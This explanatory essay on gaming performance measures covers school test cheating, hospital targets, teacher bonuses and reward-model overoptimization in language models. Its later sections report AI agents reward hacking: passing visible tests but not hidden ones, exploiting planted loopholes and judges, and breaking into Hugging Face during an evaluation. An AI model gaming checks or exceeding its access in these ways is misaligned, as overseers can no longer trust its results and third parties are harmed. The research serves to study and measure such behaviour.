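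Suspicious answers and a jump and later fall in test scores can each have innocent causes, but in honest classes the two are almost unrelated. Jacob and Levitt counted how much more often the jump and fall appeared in classes with suspicious answers than in other classes, and attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on at least one of four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year, depending on how strict a cutoff they used. When they shuffled pupils at random into imaginary classes and ran the same analysis, it no longer showed cheating.

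In spring 2002 the school system let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official exam, under conditions that prevented teachers from interfering. The table shows how much reading scores had risen since spring 2001, in points on the test's scale. The average class in the city gained 14.3 points on the official exam.

| Classrooms chosen for the retest | Gain on the official exam | Gain on the retest |
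|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers but no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the retest, the classes most likely to have cheated lost 16 of the 29 points they had gained. Randomly chosen classes also lost about 2, perhaps because pupils tried less hard the second time, so cheating probably accounts for about 14. The remaining gain was close to a normal year's progress. Jacob and Levitt had guessed that teachers were hiding poor results in the classes with suspicious answers but unremarkable gains. The retest showed that children in these classes had made only about half of a normal year's progress.

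Classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept their gains on the retest. This rules out cheating by their teachers but not drilling, since a class that had practised this kind of test for months would presumably do well on the retest too.

The method misses most of the milder cheating. Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering real answers by computer. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, they caught 4% of cases. With six answers for half of the class, they caught fewer than 60%. When a good teacher had produced the same improvement honestly, they wrongly flagged the teacher only 2% of the time. Their estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. It covers altered answers but not subtler help such as extra time.

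### State tests and the national test

Cheating on this scale has little effect on a city's average score. Jacob and Levitt estimate that it occurs in between 1.1% and 2.1% of classrooms on any single test. If cheating adds 16 points to the scores of 2% of classes, the citywide average rises by about 0.3 points, compared with a normal year's gain of 14.3. Drilling could affect the average far more, because teachers can do it openly and with a clear conscience.

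American researchers look for the effects of gaming in schools by comparing results on each state's own test, which states use to judge schools, with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with low stakes for schools. Jacob, in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, defines *score inflation* as gains on the high-stakes test that outpace gains on the low-stakes one. He found considerable inflation in several states, including some with quite different testing systems. In Texas, researchers gave pupils in 20 elementary schools three other tests and compared the results with their state scores. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* concludes that this and other comparisons raise "serious questions about the validity of the gains" on the state test.

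Fuller, Wright and colleagues (2007) tracked fourth-grade results from 1992 to 2006. The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, required states to test pupils every year and rate schools on the results. Results in many states apparently kept rising after that, while the earlier growth in scores largely faded. Mathematics scores continued to improve, but more slowly than before.

Scores can rise more on a state test than on a national test without any inflation, because the two tests may cover different topics. Suppose a state test covers ten topics, and the national test covers seven of them plus three that the state doesn't teach. Pupils who really improve by 10 points on every state topic will improve by only 7 on the national test. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, therefore regard the simple comparison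 as useful only when the two trends differ greatly. They recommend finding out which parts of the test improved most, and whether those are the parts that people care about when they read the results.

How much a pass rate rises also depends on where the pass mark is set. Fuller and colleagues note that most states set a much lower standard for "proficiency" than the national test does. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the pass mark is at the old average, the pass rate rises by 4 percentage points. If it is one standard deviation higher, the pass rate rises by only 2.5 points. Part of the gap between state and national pass rates could therefore appear without any drilling, a problem that comparing average scores avoids.

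*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an essay by a critic of this research, disputes the claim that high stakes inflate scores through teaching to the test. It calls the evidence sparse and notes that part of it comes from one experiment in an unnamed school district with unnamed tests. That complaint is fair, since nobody else can check the experiment. But Jacob's comparison uses public tests in named states. It supports the claim that scores were inflated more strongly than the claim that any particular classroom practice inflated them.

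### A bonus that raised unrewarded subjects too

A randomised trial avoids many of these difficulties because chance decides which schools get the incentive. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a trial in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus based on her own pupils' progress in mathematics and language. In another 100, all the teachers in a school received the same bonus, based on the school's average progress. The remaining 100 offered no bonus. The average bonus was about 3% of a teacher's annual salary.

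After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. The average of these two differences would move a middle-ranked pupil up about 9 places in a group of 100.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman then looked for signs that the gains did not reflect real learning. Pupils in the bonus schools also scored higher in science and social studies, by 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, although those subjects earned no bonus. On questions repeated from an earlier test, which teachers could have drilled, these pupils scored 4.3 percentage points higher than the others. On new questions they scored 3.9 points higher, and the difference between the two gains is not significant. Their advantage was about the same on questions in the style of the textbook and on questions that put a familiar skill in an unfamiliar form. Weak pupils in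 the bonus schools were no more likely to miss the final tests than weak pupils in the other schools.

The gains in science and social studies seem to have come from better reading and arithmetic. Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman allowed for each pupil's improvement in mathematics and language, pupils in bonus schools had no additional advantage in the other subjects. They were slightly behind in science, which may hint at neglect but could easily be chance. The teachers probably did nothing special for science, and their pupils learned more of it because they could read better.

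Because this trial was designed to prevent gaming, it can't show how much teachers would have gamed a scheme with weaker safeguards. Outside teams of five people ran the tests in each school, checked who was taking them and graded the papers centrally the same day. A pupil who missed the final test counted against the teacher. Two cases of cheating still came to light in the second year, and the researchers excluded them from the results.

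The schools also had unusual room to improve. An earlier national survey found a quarter of Indian primary teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half doing any teaching. A teacher who is hardly teaching can spend more time on mathematics without taking it from anything else. Attendance did not rise much under the bonus, but teachers apparently worked harder when they were there. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) reports that the gains lasted. Pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonus were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language.

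Muralidharan and Sundararaman describe a different result in Kenya, where Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer tested school-wide bonuses. Scores rose while the programme ran, but pupils didn't keep the gains after it ended, and the three economists concluded that teachers had worked to raise short-term scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman caution that the effects of almost all educational programmes fade when the programmes stop, so the fading alone doesn't prove gaming. Two trials in New York and Tennessee found that bonuses had no effect on pupils' results.

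### The four-hour limit in English emergency departments

In the early 2000s the British government told hospitals in England to deal with nearly every emergency patient within four hours. Kelman and Friedman examined all 155 English hospital trusts, which each run one or more hospitals, between 2003 and 2006. They found that waiting times fell sharply, and they found no evidence of any of the predicted harmful side effects.

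The target certainly affected decisions. VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, plotted waiting times across the major English hospitals in 2011–12 and 2012–13, and the chart has a spike just below four hours. Several kinds of behaviour could produce it. A doctor might hurry to treat someone who has waited three hours and fifty minutes, a manager might move the patient to a ward to stop the clock, or a clerk might write down the wrong time. Only the clerk's behaviour is plainly gaming, and we can't separate it from the others using the spike alone.

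Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the spike to estimate the target's effects. Methods of this kind compare the actual spread of waiting times with a smooth curve that estimates the spread without a limit. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the policy cut the waits it affected by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. Kelman and Friedman had looked for predicted side effects and found none, but Gruber and colleagues found distorted medical decisions.

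Deaths within 30 days also fell by about 14% among affected patients, and deaths within a year by about 3%, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study. The benefit may not have faded by one year, because more patients die within a year than within a month, so the same number of lives saved is a smaller share of the total. The researchers estimated the cost of extending a life by one year at $43,000.

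Mortality is an unusually good audit measure because the target didn't reward hospitals for preventing deaths, and hospitals can hardly disguise them. If the target had mainly led hospitals to falsify records, mortality should not have changed. Gruber and colleagues compared patients of different severity and hospitals with different degrees of crowding, and they attribute the fall in mortality mainly to shorter waits. Their result does not rule out some false entries alongside a real improvement.

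Graham Cookson's work on waiting-time targets in the English health service gives a less favourable picture. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, the Office of Health Economics' account of that work, says the targets reduced waits but worsened other measures of quality, such as readmission rates. This fits effort substitution, for instance if hospitals discharged patients too soon to free beds. But readmissions are a poorer audit measure than deaths, because a patient who dies can't be readmitted, and a hospital that saves more frail patients may readmit more of them.

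### Does gaming grow with the stakes?

In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading on its test, and it later required pupils in three grades to pass the test to move up. Jacob and Levitt found no statistically significant change in cheating across all classes. But in classes one standard deviation below average, the two policies together raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 1.1 percentage points, from a typical rate of 1.1%. Above-average classes, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant change.

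The stakes for teachers themselves were modest. Neither policy affected their pay, and the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during the period. Cheating also depended on practical obstacles. Teachers with mixed-grade classes, who would have had to falsify two different tests, were 65% less likely to cheat than other teachers. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' exam were about 50% more likely to cheat.

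This may be why a bonus produced so little detected cheating in India, where outsiders ran the exam. In the same trial, a stronger incentive seems to have produced more learning. The trial compared individual bonuses with shared ones, which are loosely a weaker incentive because each teacher gains from her colleagues' efforts and they gain from hers. After two years, pupils whose teachers had individual bonuses were ahead by 0.28 standard deviations, against 0.15 in schools with shared bonuses. Experienced teachers on higher salaries responded less, possibly because the same bonus meant less to them.

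Gaming depends less on the total reward than on what someone gains by changing a particular number. Suppose a school earns credit for each pupil who reaches 50 marks. It earns credit for raising a pupil from 48 to 50, but none for raising another from 20 to 40. Neal and Schanzenbach, in *Left Behind by Design*, explain how such counts encourage teachers to concentrate on pupils near the pass mark and give them little reason to help those far below or safely above it. Similarly, teachers who cheated in Chicago most often altered the answers of pupils somewhat below the national average, whom a few extra marks could lift above it.

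Sales targets can have the same effect in a firm. A saleswoman who earns a £1,000 bonus for selling 100 machines in a year, and has sold 95 by December, has good reason to persuade five customers to place their January orders early. This raises her sales this year and lowers them next year, but the firm sells no more machines overall. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite a study by Oyer (1998) as evidence that people game pay schemes whose rewards do not rise in a straight line. They therefore paid Indian teachers a fixed sum for every point of improvement, with a single minimum of 5 points in the first year. Even that threshold had no visible effect on the distribution of results, unlike the four-hour limit.

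A threshold can also stop motivating those who have no hope of meeting it. Medical Xpress (2023) reports on research into another English target, that patients should start planned treatment within 18 weeks. Hospitals seemed to act to meet the target only when they were close to it. The effect disappeared in the financial years 2020–21 and 2021–22, when the pandemic put the target out of reach for most hospitals. The researchers did not set out to study motives, but they suggest that hospitals may have chosen patients by their position relative to the target instead of by clinical need, because treating someone who had already waited 19 weeks would not improve the figures.

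So higher stakes in Chicago increased gaming among the teachers they threatened, and more so where cheating was easy. None of these studies examined an incentive that rose in many small steps, so they can't show whether gaming increases steadily with pressure, levels off, or starts suddenly at some point.

### The measurements side by side

The measurements are strongest where someone made an independent check. Chicago retested little more than 100 classrooms, while the grades that Jacob and Levitt studied had about 5,000 a year. The Indian researchers had to set and run two extra exams. Most schools and hospitals have no comparable check, and the people who game a measure most skilfully try to leave no trace. A low figure may therefore mean either that people behaved honestly or that their gaming went undetected.

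| Setting | Incentive | Gain on the proxy | Gain on the audit measure | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago classes most likely to have cheated (Jacob and Levitt) | Probation for schools, pupils held back | 28.8 points in reading | 12.6 points on a supervised retest | False scores; in another group, they hid weak progress |
| Several American states (Jacob) | Schools judged on state tests | Larger than on the national test | Smaller than on the state tests | Considerable score inflation |
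| Primary schools in India, two years (Muralidharan and Sundararaman) | Bonus of about 3% of salary | 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics, 0.17 in language | 0.11 in science, 0.18 in social studies | None found, apart from two cases of cheating |
| Schools in Kenya (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer) | Bonus shared by a school's teachers | Scores rose during the programme | Pupils did not retain the gains | Possibly effort spent on short-term scores |
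| English emergency departments (Gruber and colleagues) | Four-hour limit | Affected waits 21 minutes shorter | Deaths within 30 days down by 14% | Distorted medical decisions, more admissions |
| English hospital trusts (OHE) | Waiting-time targets | Shorter waits | Worse readmission rates | Possible loss of quality |

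## How much overoptimization has been measured in machine learning?

Unlike most schools and hospitals, researchers who train language models can score every answer on both the proxy and an audit measure at every stage of optimization, then repeat the experiment with one thing changed. Human judgements are the obvious audit measure, but plotting a single curve of audit score against amount of optimization takes more of them than most researchers can afford.

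### A reward model in place of people

In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided that cost with their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. It scored pairs of answers written by a GPT-3 language model, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models to serve as the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

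One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100, the top answer by proxy score was about a tornado, and it scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and it scored slightly higher than "A sponge" on the gold model. Results for single questions are this erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

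For best-of-n, the average gold score followed the curve given earlier, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning it followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The starting model's average score is set at zero. A larger $\alpha$ makes the curve rise more steeply at first, and a larger $\beta$ makes it bend down sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$.

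The next table uses invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, which put the peak at $d = 2$, or 4 nats.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

With these numbers, choosing the best of 16 answers achieves 90% of the possible gain, and choosing from 1,000 loses only 5% of it. The gain disappears entirely at about 24 million answers per question. Divergence increases slowly in best-of-n because it grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a long run can go much further past the peak.

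Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different forms on their data, and the one for reinforcement learning must be wrong near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold score for samples of up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). None of the school and hospital studies described earlier made a comparable prediction in advance.

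### What larger reward models and more data buy

Larger proxies gave better results. In the best-of-n experiments, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters in the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a given size. In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fit every size and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies helped mostly by being harder to exploit.

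More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

Enlarging the language model that wrote the answers had less effect. In a comparison of only two sizes, the model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

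Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve whose standard deviation is $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a divergence of $K$ nats, the gain on the goal can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

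where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. As with the job applicants earlier, a search through more answers brings smaller and smaller gains, and it brings none at all if the comparisons contain no information about the extra answers.

The formula implies that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimization. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and doubling the gain achieved with 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

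Aouad and colleagues tested this part of the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, but plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better when the researchers added random errors to the labels. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. In every case, the researchers added comparisons by adding questions, with 300 comparisons for each, so the gain may have come from more varied questions and not from the number of comparisons. The bound limits only how high the gold score can go and doesn't predict how far the score falls after the peak.

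### The same hump without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), they take pairs of answers that people have compared and train the language model to make the preferred answer more probable, and the rejected one less probable, than in the starting model. The language model then contains an implicit reward, which is high for answers that training has made much more probable.

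In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied how strongly each method kept the model close to its starting point. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summary was better than one written by a person.

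The share of wins rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Models that were only weakly constrained to stay near that point did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no overoptimization. The rise and fall remained after correcting for the length of summaries, so length can't be the whole explanation. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to gaps in the training data, which leave the model's probabilities for most possible answers unconstrained.

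Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. So the evidence for a hump is much stronger than for any particular equation.

### Other possible shapes

A rise followed by a fall is one of four ways the goal can respond as best-of-n draws more answers, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). The goal can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Which happens depends on how true quality varies with an answer's rank on the proxy.

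Their simplest experiment shows that a small flaw in the proxy can produce the hump. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy agree with the true reward except among its top-scoring answers, where higher proxy scores meant worse answers. When this reversal affected only the top 5%, a gentler selection rule that sometimes passed over the highest scorer achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, starting at around 50 answers. That threshold is roughly what one would expect, since the highest scorer among 50 answers comes from the top 5%, where the proxy is misleading, about 92% of the time.

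Khalaf and colleagues also claim to prove that the curve can turn at most once, for any bounded true reward. That is too strong. Let $u$ be an answer's rank on the proxy, from 0 to 1, and suppose its true quality is

$$1 + u - 2u^{10} + u^{100}.$$

The best of $n$ answers then has an average quality of

$$1 + \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{2n}{n+10} + \frac{n}{n+100}.$$

This rises from 1.33 for a single answer to 1.35 for two, falls to 0.64 at about 58, and then climbs back towards 1. The claim does hold if true quality changes direction no more than once as the proxy rank rises. A developer would have to check whether this is true for a real reward model by looking at the rare answers that the proxy ranks highest.

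When Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on the preferences of a gold model, the gold model's score in some runs showed the familiar rise and fall as selection by the proxy increased. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, it was best not to select with it.

### How good is the gold standard?

In all these experiments, the audit measure is a model or a simple function that the researchers chose. A fall in the gold score shows that two models' scores have diverged, but doesn't directly show that people would find the answers worse.

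Using a gold model in place of human judgment could make overoptimization look smaller or larger than it is. If the gold model, like the proxy, overrates confident answers, optimization will make the answers more confident and raise both scores, and the experiment will record an improvement that people wouldn't notice. The gold model might also underrate unusual answers that people would like, which would make the measured decline too steep. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the gap between the labels and what people really want, and that different reward models may be substantially correlated.

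Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use human judgements instead. They start with texts that several people have rated, including summaries and translations, and give more weight to the texts that score higher on a proxy. For a KL divergence of $K$, they predict that the average human rating will rise by about

$$A\sqrt{K} + BK.$$

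This is Gao's best-of-n formula in different notation, with $A$ for $\alpha$ and $-B$ for $\beta$, but Choi and colleagues derive the coefficients without running the optimization. $A$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the correlation between proxy and human rating, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. $B$ depends on whether texts with unusual proxy scores are better or worse than average, and on how lopsided the proxy's distribution is. If everything follows bell curves, $B$ is zero and the gain never levels off, as in the earlier theorems.

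They estimated both numbers from 30% of the texts and predicted the gain on the other 70%. The predictions had smaller errors than those from $A$ alone, which suggests that even under mild pressure a correlation isn't enough to fully predict the gain. But they tested only very mild pressure, with divergences up to 0.10 nats, while choosing the better of two answers produces 0.19. A negative $B$ in this range means that the gain has begun to slow, but doesn't show that it will later reverse. In a small trial that trained a model, the gain was about half what this kind of reweighting would give at the same divergence, and a reward model did the scoring instead of people.

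So the human evidence covers the beginning of the curve, while the evidence for a decline comes mostly from models judging models.

### Accurate judges that train worse writers

Developers now often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested such judges on short stories, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on readers' votes on Reddit. It agreed with readers' votes 79% of the time on stories it hadn't seen.

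The researchers trained smaller judges to agree with this gold model, then used each judge to train a model that writes stories. The writing model produced new pairs of stories throughout training, so the judge kept evaluating stories unlike the ones it had learned from. The gold model compared the resulting stories, and the researchers converted its comparisons into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often one side will win.

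One 4-billion-parameter judge, which wrote out its reasoning, agreed with the gold model 83.2% of the time after training, up from 60.0%. The writer trained with this judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, this drop means the gold model would prefer the writer's stories from when it was rated 803 to those from step 460 about 85% of the time. A writer trained with the same judge before the judge's own training was slightly ahead at step 460, with a rating of 542.

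Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on the fixed test, at every size, than judges that reasoned. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writers they trained reached a higher peak rating, including 961 at 4 billion parameters. As Gibbons's model of bonuses would suggest, a judge's agreement with the gold model beforehand did not reliably predict how well it worked as a reward.

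The two kinds of judge differed in training as well as in reasoning, so Raychev and colleagues don't conclude that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit. The results also depend on a gold model that disagrees with readers on about one pair in five, even for ordinary stories. When the researchers repeated part of the comparison with a different model as the evaluator, the overall result was inconclusive.

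### Cheating in current systems

The curves show averages, and most come from small models. They don't show how often a current system cheats on real tasks.

Overoptimization is easiest to look for in programming, because developers commonly judge an AI agent's code by running tests on it. (An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but a second, hidden set combined the same features as a real user would. An agent that passed every visible test but only 70% of the hidden ones would have a gap of 30 percentage points.

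Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but a gap remained between visible and hidden test scores, and it was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking. Some of it may not be hacking, since an agent could build every feature properly and still fail to make them work together. Part of the gap may also reflect differences in what the two sets of tests cover, as with state and national exams. The comparison also misses any shortcut that passes both sets.

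*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can record with certainty whether an agent has used one. Nobody has to infer cheating from a gap in scores. The method can be added to many kinds of task, whereas earlier tests of cheating mostly covered a single kind, such as coding or chess. But the measured rate of cheating applies only to the planted loopholes, which may be easier or harder to find than those that developers leave by accident.

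Systems can also come to exploit a score without any change to their weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in commercial use whose written instructions were repeatedly revised to satisfy a language-model judge. After one revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects, the audit measure, did not change. This is a single incident from Wahi's own earlier work.

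Cheating also makes it harder to measure what systems can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. The 24-fold difference doesn't show how often the model cheated, because a few long tasks can have a large effect on the estimate.

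*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why hacking should get worse as models improve. In their account, any evaluator compresses a complicated goal into a simple score, and a more capable model is better at finding poor behaviour that scores as well as good work.

The measurements so far don't show that overoptimization steadily increases with model size. Gao's larger language model overoptimized no more than the smaller one, Rafailov's larger models overoptimized less, and Zhao's smaller models had the wider gaps. A more capable model can often earn the reward by doing the task as intended, so it has less to gain from a shortcut. But Wang and colleagues also expect capable agents to find new kinds of exploit, such as rewriting the tests or tampering with the software that records the score. The overoptimization curves can't test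 this prediction because they come from models that could only write an answer or a summary. Agents with wider access can attempt such exploits. METR concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

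## Are stronger incentives and stronger optimization the same kind of pressure?

The school studies relate results to the money or sanctions at stake. A bonus, for example, gives a teacher a reason to look for ways to raise scores. Gao's curves relate results to KL divergence, which measures how far a model has already moved from its initial policy. Plotting both on one graph would require a way to convert one measure into the other.

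### Motive and distance

Suppose that in two schools, moving a distance $d$ from ordinary practice changes the goal by $d - d^2/4$, the illustrative curve used earlier for best-of-n. The goal improves most at $d = 2$. In school A, outsiders run the exam, and a bonus of $s$ per cent of salary moves teachers a distance of $1.5s/(s+3)$. In school B, teachers supervise their own pupils' exam, which gives them more room to cheat, and the same bonus moves them a distance of $4s/(s+3)$.

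| Bonus (% of salary) | Distance, school A | Gain on the goal, school A | Distance, school B | Gain on the goal, school B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.81 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 1.4 | 0.89 | 3.6 | 0.36 |

A study of school A would find that larger bonuses always help, while a study of school B would find that results get worse once the bonus passes 3%. Yet moving a given distance from the original behavior has the same effect in both schools. Comparing how results change with bonus size therefore doesn't prove whether the underlying mechanisms are the same or different.

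In training, a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model corresponds to a larger bonus. If rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best trade-off between reward and penalty lies $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the starting model, so halving the penalty quadruples the distance. Without a penalty, the size of the rewards may not matter, because many training programs rescale them to a standard spread before using them. Doubling every reward then changes nothing, and the distance depends largely on how long training lasts. Best-of-n applies optimization without giving the model any incentive.

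Researchers could instead measure how far incentives move behaviour in schools. The teacher in the earlier two-task example divides her time equally between tested skills and reasoning when she has no bonus, and spends 80% of it on tested skills when she earns £3 a mark. If those shares are treated as probabilities, she has moved 0.19 nats. Dropping reasoning altogether would move her 0.69. Gao's best-of-n samples reached about 10 nats, but a nat has no fixed meaning across systems, so this doesn't show that the pressure was fifteen times as strong. A record of every sentence the teacher speaks in class would probably give a far larger number than her timetable does, for the same change in her teaching.

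The vertical axes match better, since retests and gold reward models are both audit measures. But a gold model rescores the same answer, while Chicago's retest collected new ones. If a teacher has altered an answer sheet, a second examiner who marks that sheet will be fooled too. Rescoring the same answer is less of a problem for a chatbot, because the user wants the answer itself, whereas an exam script is only useful as evidence of what the pupil knows.

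### Years in use

In institutions, the age of a measure may correspond to optimization distance better than the size of a reward does, because each year gives people another chance to find or copy a shortcut. Daniel Koretz, then a social scientist at RAND, told Education Week (2001) that if officials reused the same high-stakes test every year, "students' scores will skyrocket". He was giving an expert's judgement, not a measured result, to explain why officials have to write new versions of the test and adjust for differences in difficulty.

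A policy experiment that paid for results on standardised exams provides more direct evidence. *Cheating and Incentives* (Martinelli, Parker and colleagues, 2018) estimates how many students cheated when the scheme paid students, only teachers, or nobody. Cheating was more common where students were paid, and in those groups the number of students cheating per classroom grew over time. The researchers suggest that students may have learned to cheat. If so, the incentive changed behaviour more the longer it lasted, as a longer training run changes a model more.

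Evidence that measures wear out is much less useful here than it first appears. Meyer and Gupta argued in 1994 that performance indicators tend to run down until they correlate only weakly with performance, a pattern known as the *performance paradox*. In their account, as van Thiel and Leeuw (2002) explain in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, this happens in four ways:

- Everyone really improves, so the indicator has few bad performers left to detect.
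- People learn what the indicator covers and manipulate it or neglect everything else.
- Organisations replace weak performers with strong ones.
- Managers ignore the differences that remain.

Gaming means learning what the indicator covers. British hospitals did this when they had to operate on patients within two years. The two years started at the first consultation, so hospitals postponed it.

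A measure can look just as degraded when performance has really improved. Suppose pupils' competence has a standard deviation of 10 marks and exam luck one of 5. Competence then accounts for 80% of the variance in scores. If good teaching raises the weaker pupils and halves the standard deviation of competence to 5, that share falls to 50%. The exam is now a worse guide to who is ahead, although every pupil knows at least as much as before. Meyer (2003), in *The running down of performance measures*, argues more generally that improvement in a measure usually shrinks the measured differences, whether or not performance has improved.

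An old indicator can also understate performance. Van Thiel and Leeuw cite a study of the Dutch police, which found that they solved a smaller share of crimes while arresting more offenders. One reason was that they increasingly caught groups who had committed a crime together, so they solved fewer crimes per arrest. A graph of an indicator's accuracy against its age would mix all these effects, so it is no substitute for Gao's curve.

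Another possible counterpart is the number of approaches people have tried. If 150 schools each tried a different one and all then copied whichever scored best, the best-of-n formula would give a shift of 4 nats. But none of the field studies from Chicago, India or England counted approaches.

### More capable programs

Skill affects how many shortcuts a person or program can take. Researchers can easily vary a program's capability in an experiment, but not the skill of teachers or hospital managers. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained programs in four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards and compared each with the true reward. They defined optimization power as the range of behaviour a program can effectively search, and varied it mainly by making the networks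 100 to 10,000 times larger.

Larger networks earned less true reward with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly. In one traffic simulation, the program controlled cars joining a motorway. The goal was short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, networks stopped their cars on the slip road instead, so that motorway traffic never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because some cars never arrived. No one could have predicted this change from the results for smaller networks.

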